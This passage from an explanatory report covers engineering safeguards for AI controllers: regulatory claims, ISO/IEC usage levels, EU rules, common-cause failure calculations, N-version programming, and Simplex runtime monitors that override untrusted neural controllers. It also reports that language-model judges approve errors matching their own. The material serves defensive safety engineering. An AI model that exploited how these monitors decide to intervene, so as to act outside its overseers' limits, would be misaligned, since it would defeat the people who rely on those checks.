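**Something else prevents the hazard.** This claim fits the vessel's high-pressure trip. Adelard discusses human supervision and several types of automatic monitor, including ones that check the AI's inputs or outputs. A monitor must intervene early enough to prevent harm, but if it restricts the AI too much, the plant loses the benefit of using AI.

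Adelard and the nine agencies differ on what should take over from the AI. The agencies mention conventional automation first. Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person. It thinks a conventional substitute will rarely be available, because a plant that had one would have little reason to use AI. But a fallback only has to keep the process safe, which is often much easier than doing the AI's whole job. On the vessel, closing a valve is enough. Adelard's doubt is more justified for processes with no simple safe state.

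**The AI removes greater risks than it adds.** A robot that clears radioactive waste may make mistakes, but it can keep people out of a dangerous area. Adelard accepts that such a benefit could justify the remaining risk if that risk is tolerable and the operator has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. This is the easiest of the three claims to abuse, because it depends on comparing a benefit the operator hopes for with failures that are hard to predict. It also doesn't justify leaving out a cheap separate safeguard, because adding one would reduce the risk further.

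The strength of any of these cases depends on how much the AI can do. Adelard distinguishes systems that inform, advise, exercise limited control or act with full autonomy, and recommends that researchers develop methods for the first three before attempting the last. Without major progress, it expects fully autonomous AI to be acceptable only where all its possible behaviour is safe, for example in a robot confined to an enclosed space. Updates are also a problem because a small change to a trained model can alter its behaviour in unrelated situations, so the operator may have to repeat the tests.

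Adelard wrote the report as research for the regulator. Its three claims are not legal requirements, but they show how existing British law could accommodate an AI.

### The international classification and its critics

In January 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published *ISO/IEC TR 5469*, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It classifies an AI system partly by its role in relation to a safety function.

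| Usage level | Role of the AI | An example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | in the safety-related system, able to make automatic decisions | a model that decides when to close the shutdown valve |
| A2 | in the safety-related system, unable to make such decisions | a model that reports drift in the trip's transmitter |
| B1 and B2 | a tool for developing the safety system, with or without automatic decisions | a model that helps to write the trip's program |
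| C | outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | an AI in the control loop whose errors create demands on the trip |
| D | outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of segregation and limits on its behaviour | a model that analyses exported production records |

A second scale sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can assess Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A small decision tree that an engineer can read in full might be Class I, while a large neural network might fall into Class II or III. Moving an AI out of the safety function changes its usage level and reduces what its designer has to prove about the model.

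Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that a technical report is informative, so nobody has to follow it. Courts and other outside bodies may still treat it as evidence of good practice, so its technical assumptions matter.

Ladkin mainly criticizes how ISO and IEC describe an AI system. In their description, a "model" holds knowledge, and an "algorithm" uses the model and other inputs to produce a result such as a prediction. The algorithm has no safety role of its own, and engineers can often check it like ordinary software. Ladkin contrasts this with adaptive control, in which a neural network helps steer a machine and may keep learning as it does so. NASA flew aircraft with such controllers from the 1990s. The network in these controllers helps issue the commands, so a wrong output can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that the ISO/IEC report's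 analysis does not apply to these systems.

A defender could answer that the trained network is the model and the software that runs it is the algorithm, which would remove most of the mismatch. Ladkin also relies on the difference between a prediction and a command, although he concedes that the ISO and IEC text gives a prediction as only one example of an output. His stronger objection is that the report defines neither "model" nor "algorithm", so readers can reach different conclusions about which part needs a safety assessment. His criticism does not affect the usage levels, which would still place an AI in the vessel's control loop at level C. He also says that any added safety function has to sit between the adaptive controller and the actuators, which is where an independent safeguard would act.

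In 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting *ISO/IEC TS 22440* to succeed *TR 5469*. They planned three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike *TR 5469*, which is a technical report, a technical specification can contain requirements that a user must meet to claim compliance.

### European Union law

The EU AI Act applies its main safety duties to AI systems it classes as high-risk, which include safety components used in running road traffic and in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A backup is therefore one acceptable method, and the article does not require it to be independent of the AI.

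Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. It doesn't specify whether the button's signal may pass through the AI's own software.

These duties were due to begin applying in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as the utilities above, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law.

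The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to define the limits of a machine's safety functions in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A control system whose behaviour evolves must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Emergency stops must work in every operating mode and must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

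If a safety component uses machine learning and its behaviour can evolve, an outside body has to assess it before sale. A manufacturer can avoid this requirement by letting an AI steer a robot arm while fixed logic limits where the arm can move. The Regulation does not require the fixed logic to run on a separate processor, so the manufacturer still has to decide how much hardware the two can safely share.

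## How much safety does a second or third safeguard add?

Standards such as IEC 61511 state the protection a trip must give as a number, so an engineer considering a second trip for the example vessel must calculate its contribution. The usual measure is the average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the trip does nothing when the pressure passes 9.2 bar. A second trip lowers this probability a great deal, but a third identical one adds much less because some faults disable all of them together.

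### One channel, then two

A channel here is one complete chain of transmitter, logic and shutdown valve. A fail-safe trip shows some faults at once by closing the valve, so what matters here is the hidden ones, such as a seized valve, which can last until the next test or demand. The calculation needs three quantities:

- **λ** (lambda) is the rate at which one channel develops hidden dangerous faults, per hour.
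- **T** is the number of hours between tests.
- **β** (beta) is the share of those faults that come from a common cause and disable every channel.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of teaching slides, assume that λ is constant and that each test returns the channel to a state as good as new. The probability that a channel has failed by t hours after a test is then 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It climbs from zero just after a test to about λT just before the next one. A demand can come at any time in between, so the average is what counts:

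one channel: λT/2

Suppose λ is 2×10⁻⁶ per hour, or one hidden fault in about 57 years, and technicians test the trip once a year, so T is 8,760 hours. The result is 0.0088, or one missed demand in about 114.

Now the engineer adds a second, identical channel, and either can shut the inlet. If the two fail independently, the probability that both have failed by time t is (λt)². The average of t² over the interval is T²/3, which gives:

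two independent channels: (λT)²/3

This comes to 0.0001, about 86 times better than one channel. Squaring 0.0088 gives a figure a quarter lower. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, explains the gap. Technicians test both channels on the same day, so both are most likely to have failed in the weeks just before the next test. The shared schedule makes the channels slightly dependent, even if they share no physical parts. Testing them six months apart would cut the 0.0001 figure by 38 per cent.

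Real channels also share causes of failure, such as the wax in the sensing tube or the badly adjusted test gauge. The standard way to include these is to split λ in two. Faults at the rate (1−β)λ affect one channel only, and faults at the rate βλ affect both. Against the shared faults the pair is no better than a single channel, so their contribution has the single-channel form:

two channels: ((1−β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

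With β at 5 per cent, the first term is 0.00009 and the second is 0.00044, for a total of about 0.0005. Shared faults make up one in twenty hidden faults but account for 83 per cent of the remaining missed demands. The second channel makes the trip about 17 times less likely to miss a demand, compared with 86 times if there were no shared faults.

That is still a large gain. IEC standards sort safeguards into four safety integrity levels, each covering a tenfold range of failure probability, and on this measure the second channel moves the trip from level 2 to level 3.

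### Why a third channel adds so little

For three channels, any one of which suffices, the independent term becomes ((1−β)λT)³/4. The shared term does not change.

| Share of common-cause faults (β) | Two channels | Three channels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | 0.0000013 |
| 1% | 0.00019 | 0.00009 |
| 5% | 0.00053 | 0.00044 |
| 10% | 0.00096 | 0.00088 |

If failures were fully independent, the third channel would make the trip 76 times less likely to fail. With β at 5 per cent, it lowers the failure probability by less than a fifth, and under this formula even a tenth channel couldn't bring that probability below 0.00044. Keeping two channels and cutting β from 5 to 1 per cent lowers it far more than adding channels does.

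The formula somewhat understates the benefit of a third channel because, as NTNU points out, it assumes that a common cause always disables every channel. Wax may plug two sensing tubes and leave the third open. SINTEF developed a correction called the PDS method, which halves the shared term when there are three channels and any one suffices. The third channel then lowers the total to about 0.0002. That reduction might well be worth paying for, but it is far smaller than the 76-fold gain.

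Changing the test schedule can achieve almost as much without new hardware. If technicians test the two channels six months apart, and check the other channel whenever they find that one has failed, a shared fault that the tests can reveal lasts at most six months. This halves the shared term and lowers the total for two channels to about 0.0003.

The weak point in these estimates is β, which no plant can measure for itself. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that, at the failure rate in this example, a channel will pass about 56 annual tests on average before it fails one. With β at 5 per cent, a fault that disables both channels would occur about once in 1,100 years. Engineers therefore take β from handbooks, but the SINTEF maintenance study that Creef cites found higher values in the field. If β is 10 per cent instead of 5, the failure probability roughly doubles for both two and three channels.

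Extra channels also need extra repairs. In another of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, two independent channels each have half the failure rate used here, and each repair takes a month. If the plant keeps running with the whole trip disconnected during repairs, the trip is unavailable for 0.15 per cent of the time. Hidden faults make it unavailable for only 0.003 per cent of the time. The plant keeps most of the second channel's benefit only if it leaves the working channel in service during repairs or stops the process.

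### Voting

In the designs described so far, any single channel could stop the plant. This catches real demands well, but each added channel can also raise a false alarm. Engineers therefore often require channels to agree before the trip acts, and a third channel becomes useful under that rule.

We can apply the same values of λ, T and β to the vessel's pressure transmitters. If the trip requires high readings from both of two transmitters, a hidden fault in either one prevents the trip, so the trip's failure probability is nearly double that of a single transmitter. If it requires high readings from any two of three, the trip fails only when at least two transmitters have failed. Each of the three possible pairs contributes ((1−β)λT)²/3, so the independent term is ((1−β)λT)².

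For false alarms, suppose each transmitter wrongly reads high once in ten years, 5 per cent of these errors affect all the transmitters together, and technicians fix a false reading from a single transmitter within days.

| Rule for tripping | Chance of missing a demand | Spurious trips |
|---|---|---|
| The only transmitter reads high | 0.0088 | one in 10 years |
| Either of two | 0.0005 | one in 5 years |
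| Both of two | 0.017 | one in 200 years |
| Any of three | 0.0004 | one in 3 to 4 years |
| Two of three | 0.0007 | one in 200 years |

Two-out-of-three voting fails to trip when needed slightly more often than a pair of transmitters in which either can trigger the trip, but it causes about a fortieth as many spurious trips. The third transmitter mostly reduces spurious trips, which also makes staff less likely to bypass the safeguard.

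The PDS method gives a worse result for the two-out-of-three rule. It applies β to each pair, and a group of three contains three pairs. If both members of any pair fail together, they can block a needed trip or cause a spurious one. The shared term therefore doubles, which raises the chance of missing a demand to about 0.0012 and the rate of spurious trips to one a century. Compared with the simple pair, the group still has far fewer spurious trips but misses more than twice as many demands.

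Voting among transmitters also doesn't make the valve more reliable. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate the failure probability of a whole trip by adding those of its sensors, logic and valves. If the vessel has three voting transmitters and one shutdown valve with a failure probability of 0.0088, the total is about 0.0095 before counting the logic, so the money for the extra transmitters would have been better spent on a second valve.

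### Ariane 501

These formulas describe faults that appear at random times, such as those caused by wear. Identical units also share design errors, which the same conditions trigger in every unit, so β for such an error is 100 per cent.

The European rocket Ariane 5 was lost in this way on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran in parallel so that the main onboard computer could switch to it if the active unit failed.

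*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traces the loss of the rocket to software carried over from Ariane 4. One routine aligned the inertial reference unit before lift-off. It had no use after that, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had made it easier to restart an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4. The routine converted a value related to horizontal speed to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4, and the value became too large about 37 seconds into the flight.

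The standby unit shut down first. The active unit hit the same error and shut down in the next cycle, 72 milliseconds later. (*Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's announcement of the findings, describes the failures as simultaneous.) The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the onboard computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions, and the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded.

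The units shut down because the specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception, an error the program has no instructions for handling. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy standby takes over. The Inquiry Board found that the project was generally biased towards protecting against random failures, and observed that here the rule had switched off two units with nothing physically wrong with them. The units could instead have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

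A third identical unit would have shut down as well. A unit with separately written software might have kept running, but this is uncertain. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the units' specification, so a second software team would not have had that information either.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming tries to avoid shared design errors by having several teams write a program from the same specification. The versions run in parallel, and a voter takes the majority result. The early calculations for this method assumed that versions written independently would also fail independently.

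In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). They had 27 students, nine at a university in Virginia and 18 at one in California, each write a simple anti-missile program from the same specification. The program had to read radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

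Six of the 27 programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence with 99 per cent confidence.

One Virginia program failed in 323 cases, and one California program failed in every one of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together. Running them side by side would have been no better than running the Virginia program alone, because the California program was never right when the Virginia program was wrong.

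This was an unlucky pair, and on average using different versions did help. A typical program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Based on the published counts, two or more of three randomly picked programs would have failed together on about 37 cases in a million, so voting would have reduced failures about 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about one case in a million, a reduction of several hundredfold.

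The shared errors were mostly subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Neither mistake came from the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

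Most of the programmers had little professional experience, and the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long. Knight and Leveson answer that the program by their most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accuse some of them of misstating what the study had done and claimed. In the original paper, they limit the result to this one application and say that N-version programming may still work, but that its reliability may be lower than the independence calculation predicts.

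Comparing different versions of a program can also detect errors, even if the versions aren't fully independent. Swedish railways ran two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and turned the signals red if the results differed. If both programs were wrong, the trains would still stop unless both made the same mistake. This works because a railway has a safe state, with the trains stopped, while Ariane 5 had none in flight.

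### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers who never spoke to each other can produce programs that fail together because some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. The programmers in their experiment gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most trouble.

The Eckhardt–Lee model, a statistical account from the same period, puts this idea into a formula. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. On an easy input θ is almost zero, and on a hard one it is higher. Suppose that two teams work with no contact at all, so that on any given input their failures really are independent. The probability that both fail on input x is then θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs that the programs will meet, it is:

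P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + (variance of θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so two such programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent, and exactly as often only if every input is equally hard.

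Suppose that 99 per cent of situations are easy enough that neither of two programs fails, and that in the other 1 per cent each program has a one in ten chance of failing. Each program then fails once in 1,000 situations. If those failures were independent, both programs would fail together once in a million situations. But both fail in one in 100 of the hard situations, which is one in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as often. Keeping the teams apart can't change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem both programs have to solve.

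Giving the two safeguards different weaknesses can change this. If A and B use different methods, each has its own θ, and the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether situations that make A more likely to fail also make B more likely to fail. The covariance can be zero or even negative. Electrical interference, for example, could disrupt the vessel's trip but not its relief valve.

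A less reliable device of a different kind can therefore reduce risk more than another good one of the same kind. The two-channel trip fails on about 0.0005 of demands, and a third identical channel reduces this to 0.0004. Suppose the engineer instead adds a mechanical device that fails on one demand in ten. If it is independent of the trip, both fail together on about 0.00005 of demands. Even if one in ten of the trip's failures also disabled the device, the combined failure rate would be about 0.0001, still a quarter of the rate with a third channel.

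It is very hard to establish by testing whether two particular designs are independent. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions are independent at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires. They also find the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify taking it for granted. Engineers therefore have to look for specific things that the designs share, as with the separate parts of the trip on the vessel.

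### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

NASA's Space Shuttle had both kinds of backup. Four onboard computers ran identical software written by IBM, and the others could outvote one that disagreed. Garman (1981) explains in *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* that there were four because NASA wanted the Shuttle to keep full capability after one failure and return safely after a second. A vote needs three computers, so the Shuttle had to start with four to still be able to vote after the first failure.

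Garman, a NASA software manager, considered this excellent protection against broken computers. But one serious software error could have stopped all four, and the Shuttle could not fly without them. In 1976 NASA decided to load different software into a fifth computer and give the astronauts a control for switching to it.

Another company, Rockwell, wrote the backup. NASA took precautions to keep the two programs separate, according to Jenkins's *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle*. Rockwell could not reuse any of IBM's code, and it used different development tools. The backup was also deliberately small, with about 12,000 words of instructions compared with 500,000 in the main software. Testing every possible path through the main software would have taken NASA an estimated 10,000 years.

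Both programs still used the same programming language and compiler, and ran on the same type of computer. Until the astronauts switched to the backup, it also relied on the main software to request data from the sensors. Garman says that both teams worked from the same specifications, while Jenkins says that the backup had its own. If Garman is right, a mistake in the specifications could have caused both programs to fail.

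NASA's first experience of the backup at a launch was a false alarm. On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle was due to launch on its first orbital flight, the backup could not synchronise with the other four computers. Rockwell had programmed it to ignore any data line on which the main software requested data at an unexpected time, so that a failing main system could not feed it bad data. That day some requests arrived 40 milliseconds out of step with the rest, so the backup ignored two of the four groups of lines that carried flight-control data.

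The error was in IBM's software. About a year earlier, programmers had slightly lengthened a delay in one routine to solve a different problem. The change created a 1 in 67 chance that most of the main software would start one cycle late whenever someone switched on the first computer. The fault had apparently shown up in a laboratory about four months before the launch, but nobody had identified it. NASA cleared the problem by restarting the computers and launched on 12 April. Garman's later *STS-1 Failure to Sync* recounts that nobody fully understood the cause until after the launch.

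According to Garman, the error would not have endangered the flight. The four main computers agreed with each other and had run without trouble for almost 30 hours. The error caused a two-day delay because the two designs scheduled tasks differently. IBM's software ran whichever task was most urgent, while Rockwell's backup gave each task a fixed slot, so IBM had to make its software's timing look regular to the backup. IBM had not converted every task, and those that fell out of step were among the unconverted ones.

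Garman reports that people on the project were still arguing in 1981 about whether the backup made the Shuttle safer. The backup, a fifth computer, protected against an error common to the other four, but it also made the system more complicated, and the main software might have matured better without it. We can't settle this from the flight record, because no crew had needed the backup by the time Jenkins wrote. NASA had meant to remove it after the test flights, but kept it because programmers were still changing the main software so often that new errors remained likely.

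### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Cost has always held back N-version programming, since several versions cost several times as much to write as one. The software-engineering blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have started experimenting with many versions again. A designer can also have one company's model check the work of another's. Both ideas depend on whether different models make different mistakes.

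In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, the researchers checked whether they had chosen the same wrong answer. On Helm, a public leaderboard where 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, the wrong answers matched 60 per cent of the time. With three wrong answers to choose from, random errors would have matched a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

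Buying models from different companies gave only limited protection against shared errors. On the second leaderboard, models from one company or with the same underlying architecture shared noticeably more errors. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the company, and the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. In separate work from the same year, Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

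These percentages measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, but not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of β. The questions were exam-style, which is very different from running a plant, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. If the link with accuracy has held since then, newer models would share more of their errors.

The agreement rate is directly relevant to schemes like the one in Gothenburg, where a disagreement stops the trains. When both models get a question wrong, they would disagree two times in three if their errors were random. At the rate measured on Helm, they disagree only two times in five, so most of their joint errors would go unnoticed.

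Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges, using each model's answers to grade the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, particularly those from its own company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. An AI that supervises an AI controller could likewise approve a bad command because it would have made the same mistake.

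## How does a simple safeguard take over from an AI controller?

The trip can protect the example vessel by shutting the inlet, which is safe at any moment. A delivery robot or a self-driving car is harder to protect because it keeps moving after the safeguard acts and may still need steering. For machines like these, engineers use runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor checks an untrusted controller and switches control to a trusted one before the machine becomes unsafe.

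The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues trace it to engineers who wanted to try new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). Researchers now use it around neural networks for much the same reason.

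### The parts and the cycle

A Simplex system has four parts:

- **The untrusted controller** does the normal work. It can be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- **The trusted controller** is simpler and usually slower or less efficient. Its designers can show that it brings the machine to safety from a known range of situations.
- **The monitor** reads the sensors and predicts what the machine will do next.
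- **The switching rule** fixes when the trusted controller takes over and when the untrusted one gets control back.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) built such a system for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. Twenty times a second, the untrusted controller proposes a speed and a rate of turn. The monitor predicts where that command would take the robot and checks whether the trusted controller could still recover from there. If it could, the robot carries out the command. If not, the monitor blocks the command and the trusted controller takes over.

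The monitor checks where each command would lead before the robot carries it out. When it refuses a command, the robot is still where the previous command left it, and the monitor had already confirmed that the trusted controller could recover from that position. A robot that starts in a recoverable position therefore stays in recoverable positions as long as it carries out only commands the monitor approves. This is true however the AI picks its commands, even if nobody can verify the AI controller.

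Returning control to the AI needs a stricter test than taking it away. If both used the same boundary, a robot near it could switch between controllers many times a second, which engineers call chattering. Jäger and colleagues return control only after the robot is back in a smaller region close to its path.

### The last moment to switch

The recoverable set contains every state from which the trusted controller would bring the machine to safety, without harm on the way, if it took over immediately. (Control engineers usually speak of a region of attraction, the set of states from which a controller settles at its target.) For a robot driving straight at a wall, the school physics formula for stopping distance gives the boundary of this set.

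Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s, its brakes slow it by 1 m/s every second, and they take 0.2 seconds to engage. The trusted controller does nothing except brake. With v for speed, t for the delay and a for the braking:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a) = 2 × 0.2 + 2² / (2 × 1) = 0.4 + 2 = 2.4 m

The robot's state is its speed and its distance from the wall, and the state is recoverable if the distance is at least what the formula gives. At 2 m/s and 2.3 metres, the robot may look normal, but it has already left the recoverable set. If it brakes now, it will still hit the wall at about 0.45 m/s. If it waited until the wall was a metre away to brake, it would hit at about 1.7 m/s. The monitor therefore has to check whether the robot can still stop, because the robot loses that ability well before any danger is visible.

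It also has to allow for the time until its next check. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the wall is 2.7 metres away, the answer depends on what the AI proposes:

- **Hold the speed at 2 m/s.** The robot will be 2.5 metres from the wall at the next check and will need 2.4 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command.
- **Speed up by 1 m/s every second.** The robot will be just under 2.5 metres away, moving at 2.1 m/s, and will need about 2.6 metres. The monitor refuses, and the trusted controller stops the robot 30 centimetres short of the wall.

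The rule still lets the AI approach the wall if it slows down. At 1 m/s, the robot needs only 0.7 metres.

### When the model is wrong

If the floor is wet and the brakes are half as effective, the delay stays the same, but the braking distance doubles.

| Speed | Stopping distance on a dry floor (1 m/s²) | Stopping distance on a wet floor (0.5 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.7 m | 1.2 m |
| 2 m/s | 2.4 m | 4.4 m |
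| 3 m/s | 5.1 m | 9.6 m |

If nobody changes the monitor's settings, the trusted controller will still take over 2.4 metres from the wall when the robot is moving at 2 m/s. It brakes on time, but the robot hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. The AI does nothing unusual, the monitor calculates correctly and the switch works. The robot crashes because its designers guaranteed a stop only if the brakes can slow it at 1 m/s².

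Designers can allow for a floor that may be wet in three ways, each with a drawback. They can assume the floor is always wet, but then the monitor intervenes two metres earlier than a dry floor requires. They can measure the floor's grip, but then the safeguard depends on a grip sensor that can fail. Or they can limit the robot's speed. A robot that can see only 2.4 metres ahead can always stop on the wet floor if it stays below about 1.45 m/s.

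### Finding the boundary for more complicated machines

Few machines have a recoverable set that fits in one line. The common mathematical tool is a Lyapunov function, a number V that engineers calculate from the machine's state and that works somewhat like stored energy. For Jäger and colleagues' robot, the state x has two parts, its sideways distance from the path and the error in its heading, and V weights and combines them:

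V(x) = xᵀPx

Here P is a small table of weights. Engineers look for a limit c such that the trusted controller always reduces V whenever V is below c. A robot that starts in the region where V is below c can then never leave it, and moves steadily back towards the path.

The region V ≤ c is an ellipse, but the true recoverable set usually has a less regular shape. To be safe, the ellipse must lie wholly inside that set, but it then leaves out some recoverable states, so the monitor interrupts the AI too early. Jäger and colleagues began with a safe ellipse and enlarged it. They divided the surrounding states into small cells and calculated whether a robot starting anywhere in each cell would reach the ellipse without straying more than a metre from its path. This took a laptop about 100 minutes for each trusted controller. They did it in advance and stored the results, so the robot only has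 to look up the cells for the bend in the path ahead. The check takes 0.03 milliseconds on average, and at worst it took about 4 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond cycle.

Jäger and colleagues also reviewed the main alternatives to switching. A safety filter adjusts each unsafe command by the smallest amount that makes it safe, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle and may not finish in time. Its commands can also oscillate rapidly near the safety boundary. Blending mixes the two controllers' commands and gives the trusted one more weight as danger grows. This makes the handover smoother, but the commands can cancel out. If the AI steers left around a post and the trusted controller steers right, the average steers straight into it. A hard switch avoids this because only one controller steers at a time.

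### Tests with learned controllers

Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one chip. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath the operating systems, divides the chip into two isolated domains. One runs the neural network under Linux, and the other runs the monitor and the trusted controller and handles the sensors and motors. If the network's output arrives late, as often happens with the hardware that speeds up neural networks, the monitor can treat the delay as a fault and switch to the trusted controller.

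They tested the design on a small rover and on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm must keep balanced upright. Cutting the pendulum's power would let the rod fall, so its trusted controller has to keep balancing it by conventional means. The monitor switches to that controller when the rod's state approaches the edge of an ellipse like the one above. Nobody could write equations for everything a rover might meet, so its monitor enforces simpler limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Nesti and colleagues report that in both machines the fallback prevented faults caused by the learned component. However, a failure of the chip, its power supply or the hypervisor would disable both domains at once, as on the common platforms that some process-plant suppliers sell. Separate computers would avoid that, but Nesti and colleagues point out that many small vehicles lack the space, weight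 allowance or power for them.

The robot built by Jäger and colleagues provides better evidence on the weak point in the braking example. They first tested it in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety calculation, and made the untrusted controller steer the wrong way for three seconds. In 4,000 runs, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres from its path, within the one-metre limit. They then tried a more realistic simulation with slipping wheels, and finally the real robot on circular tracks. They also varied how far ahead the monitor looked.

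| How far ahead the monitor looked | Matching simulation | Simulation with wheel slip | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | up to 0.98 m | 1.8–3.3 m | 5.4–11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | not tested | 1.0–1.2 m | 1.3–2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | not tested | 0.7–0.8 m | 0.6–1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | not tested | 0.4–0.5 m | 0.4–0.7 m |

The distances are the farthest the robot strayed from its path in each set-up. The setting that was safe in theory let the real robot stray by more than five metres, because the equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. Looking further ahead makes the monitor switch earlier, which adds a safety margin. But Jäger and colleagues found the necessary margin by trial and error, and there is no proof that 0.75 seconds would be enough on ice. They suggest including the missing effects in the safety calculation instead.

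The robot also had two trusted controllers to fall back on. One was slow but could recover from more positions, while the other was faster and got the robot back to its path sooner. In the matching simulation, using both let the AI drift slightly further before the monitor intervened, without breaking the limit. But the real robot, with the monitor checking half a second ahead, broke the limit in 3 of 43 interventions with both fallbacks and in none of 86 with only one. The violations happened when the system switched to the faster fallback during a recovery. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a second fallback adds another handover that can go wrong.

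Finally, a neural network trained to imitate a human operator drove the robot on an urban test track. In three runs the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path, and the fallback took over briefly about once per run. This shows that the monitor can leave a competent network in control most of the time. The tests with deliberate steering faults are better evidence of protection.

### What does sharing information cost?

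A safeguard that knows very little has to be cautious. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, try to reduce that caution by letting the AI and the safeguard exchange information.

Their starting point is an earlier design for self-driving cars called Perception Simplex. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer looks for obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

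y ≥ kx + b

The constants k and b depend on the scanner and the algorithm. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it has to be to be sure of being detected. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within the distance at which obstacles are sure to be detected. If the learned system misses an obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop. But it can't tell which lane an obstacle is in, so it also brakes for some that pose no danger.

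Synergistic Simplex adds a link in each direction between the safety layer and the learned system. Through one, the safety layer sends the limit that the learned system's plan would break and requests another plan. The safety layer checks the new plan as strictly as the old one and brakes if that plan fails too. The AI cannot use this exchange to weaken the safeguard, provided that the exchange ends while there is still room to brake. In a driving simulation where the AI had missed an obstacle, the car replanned and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs.

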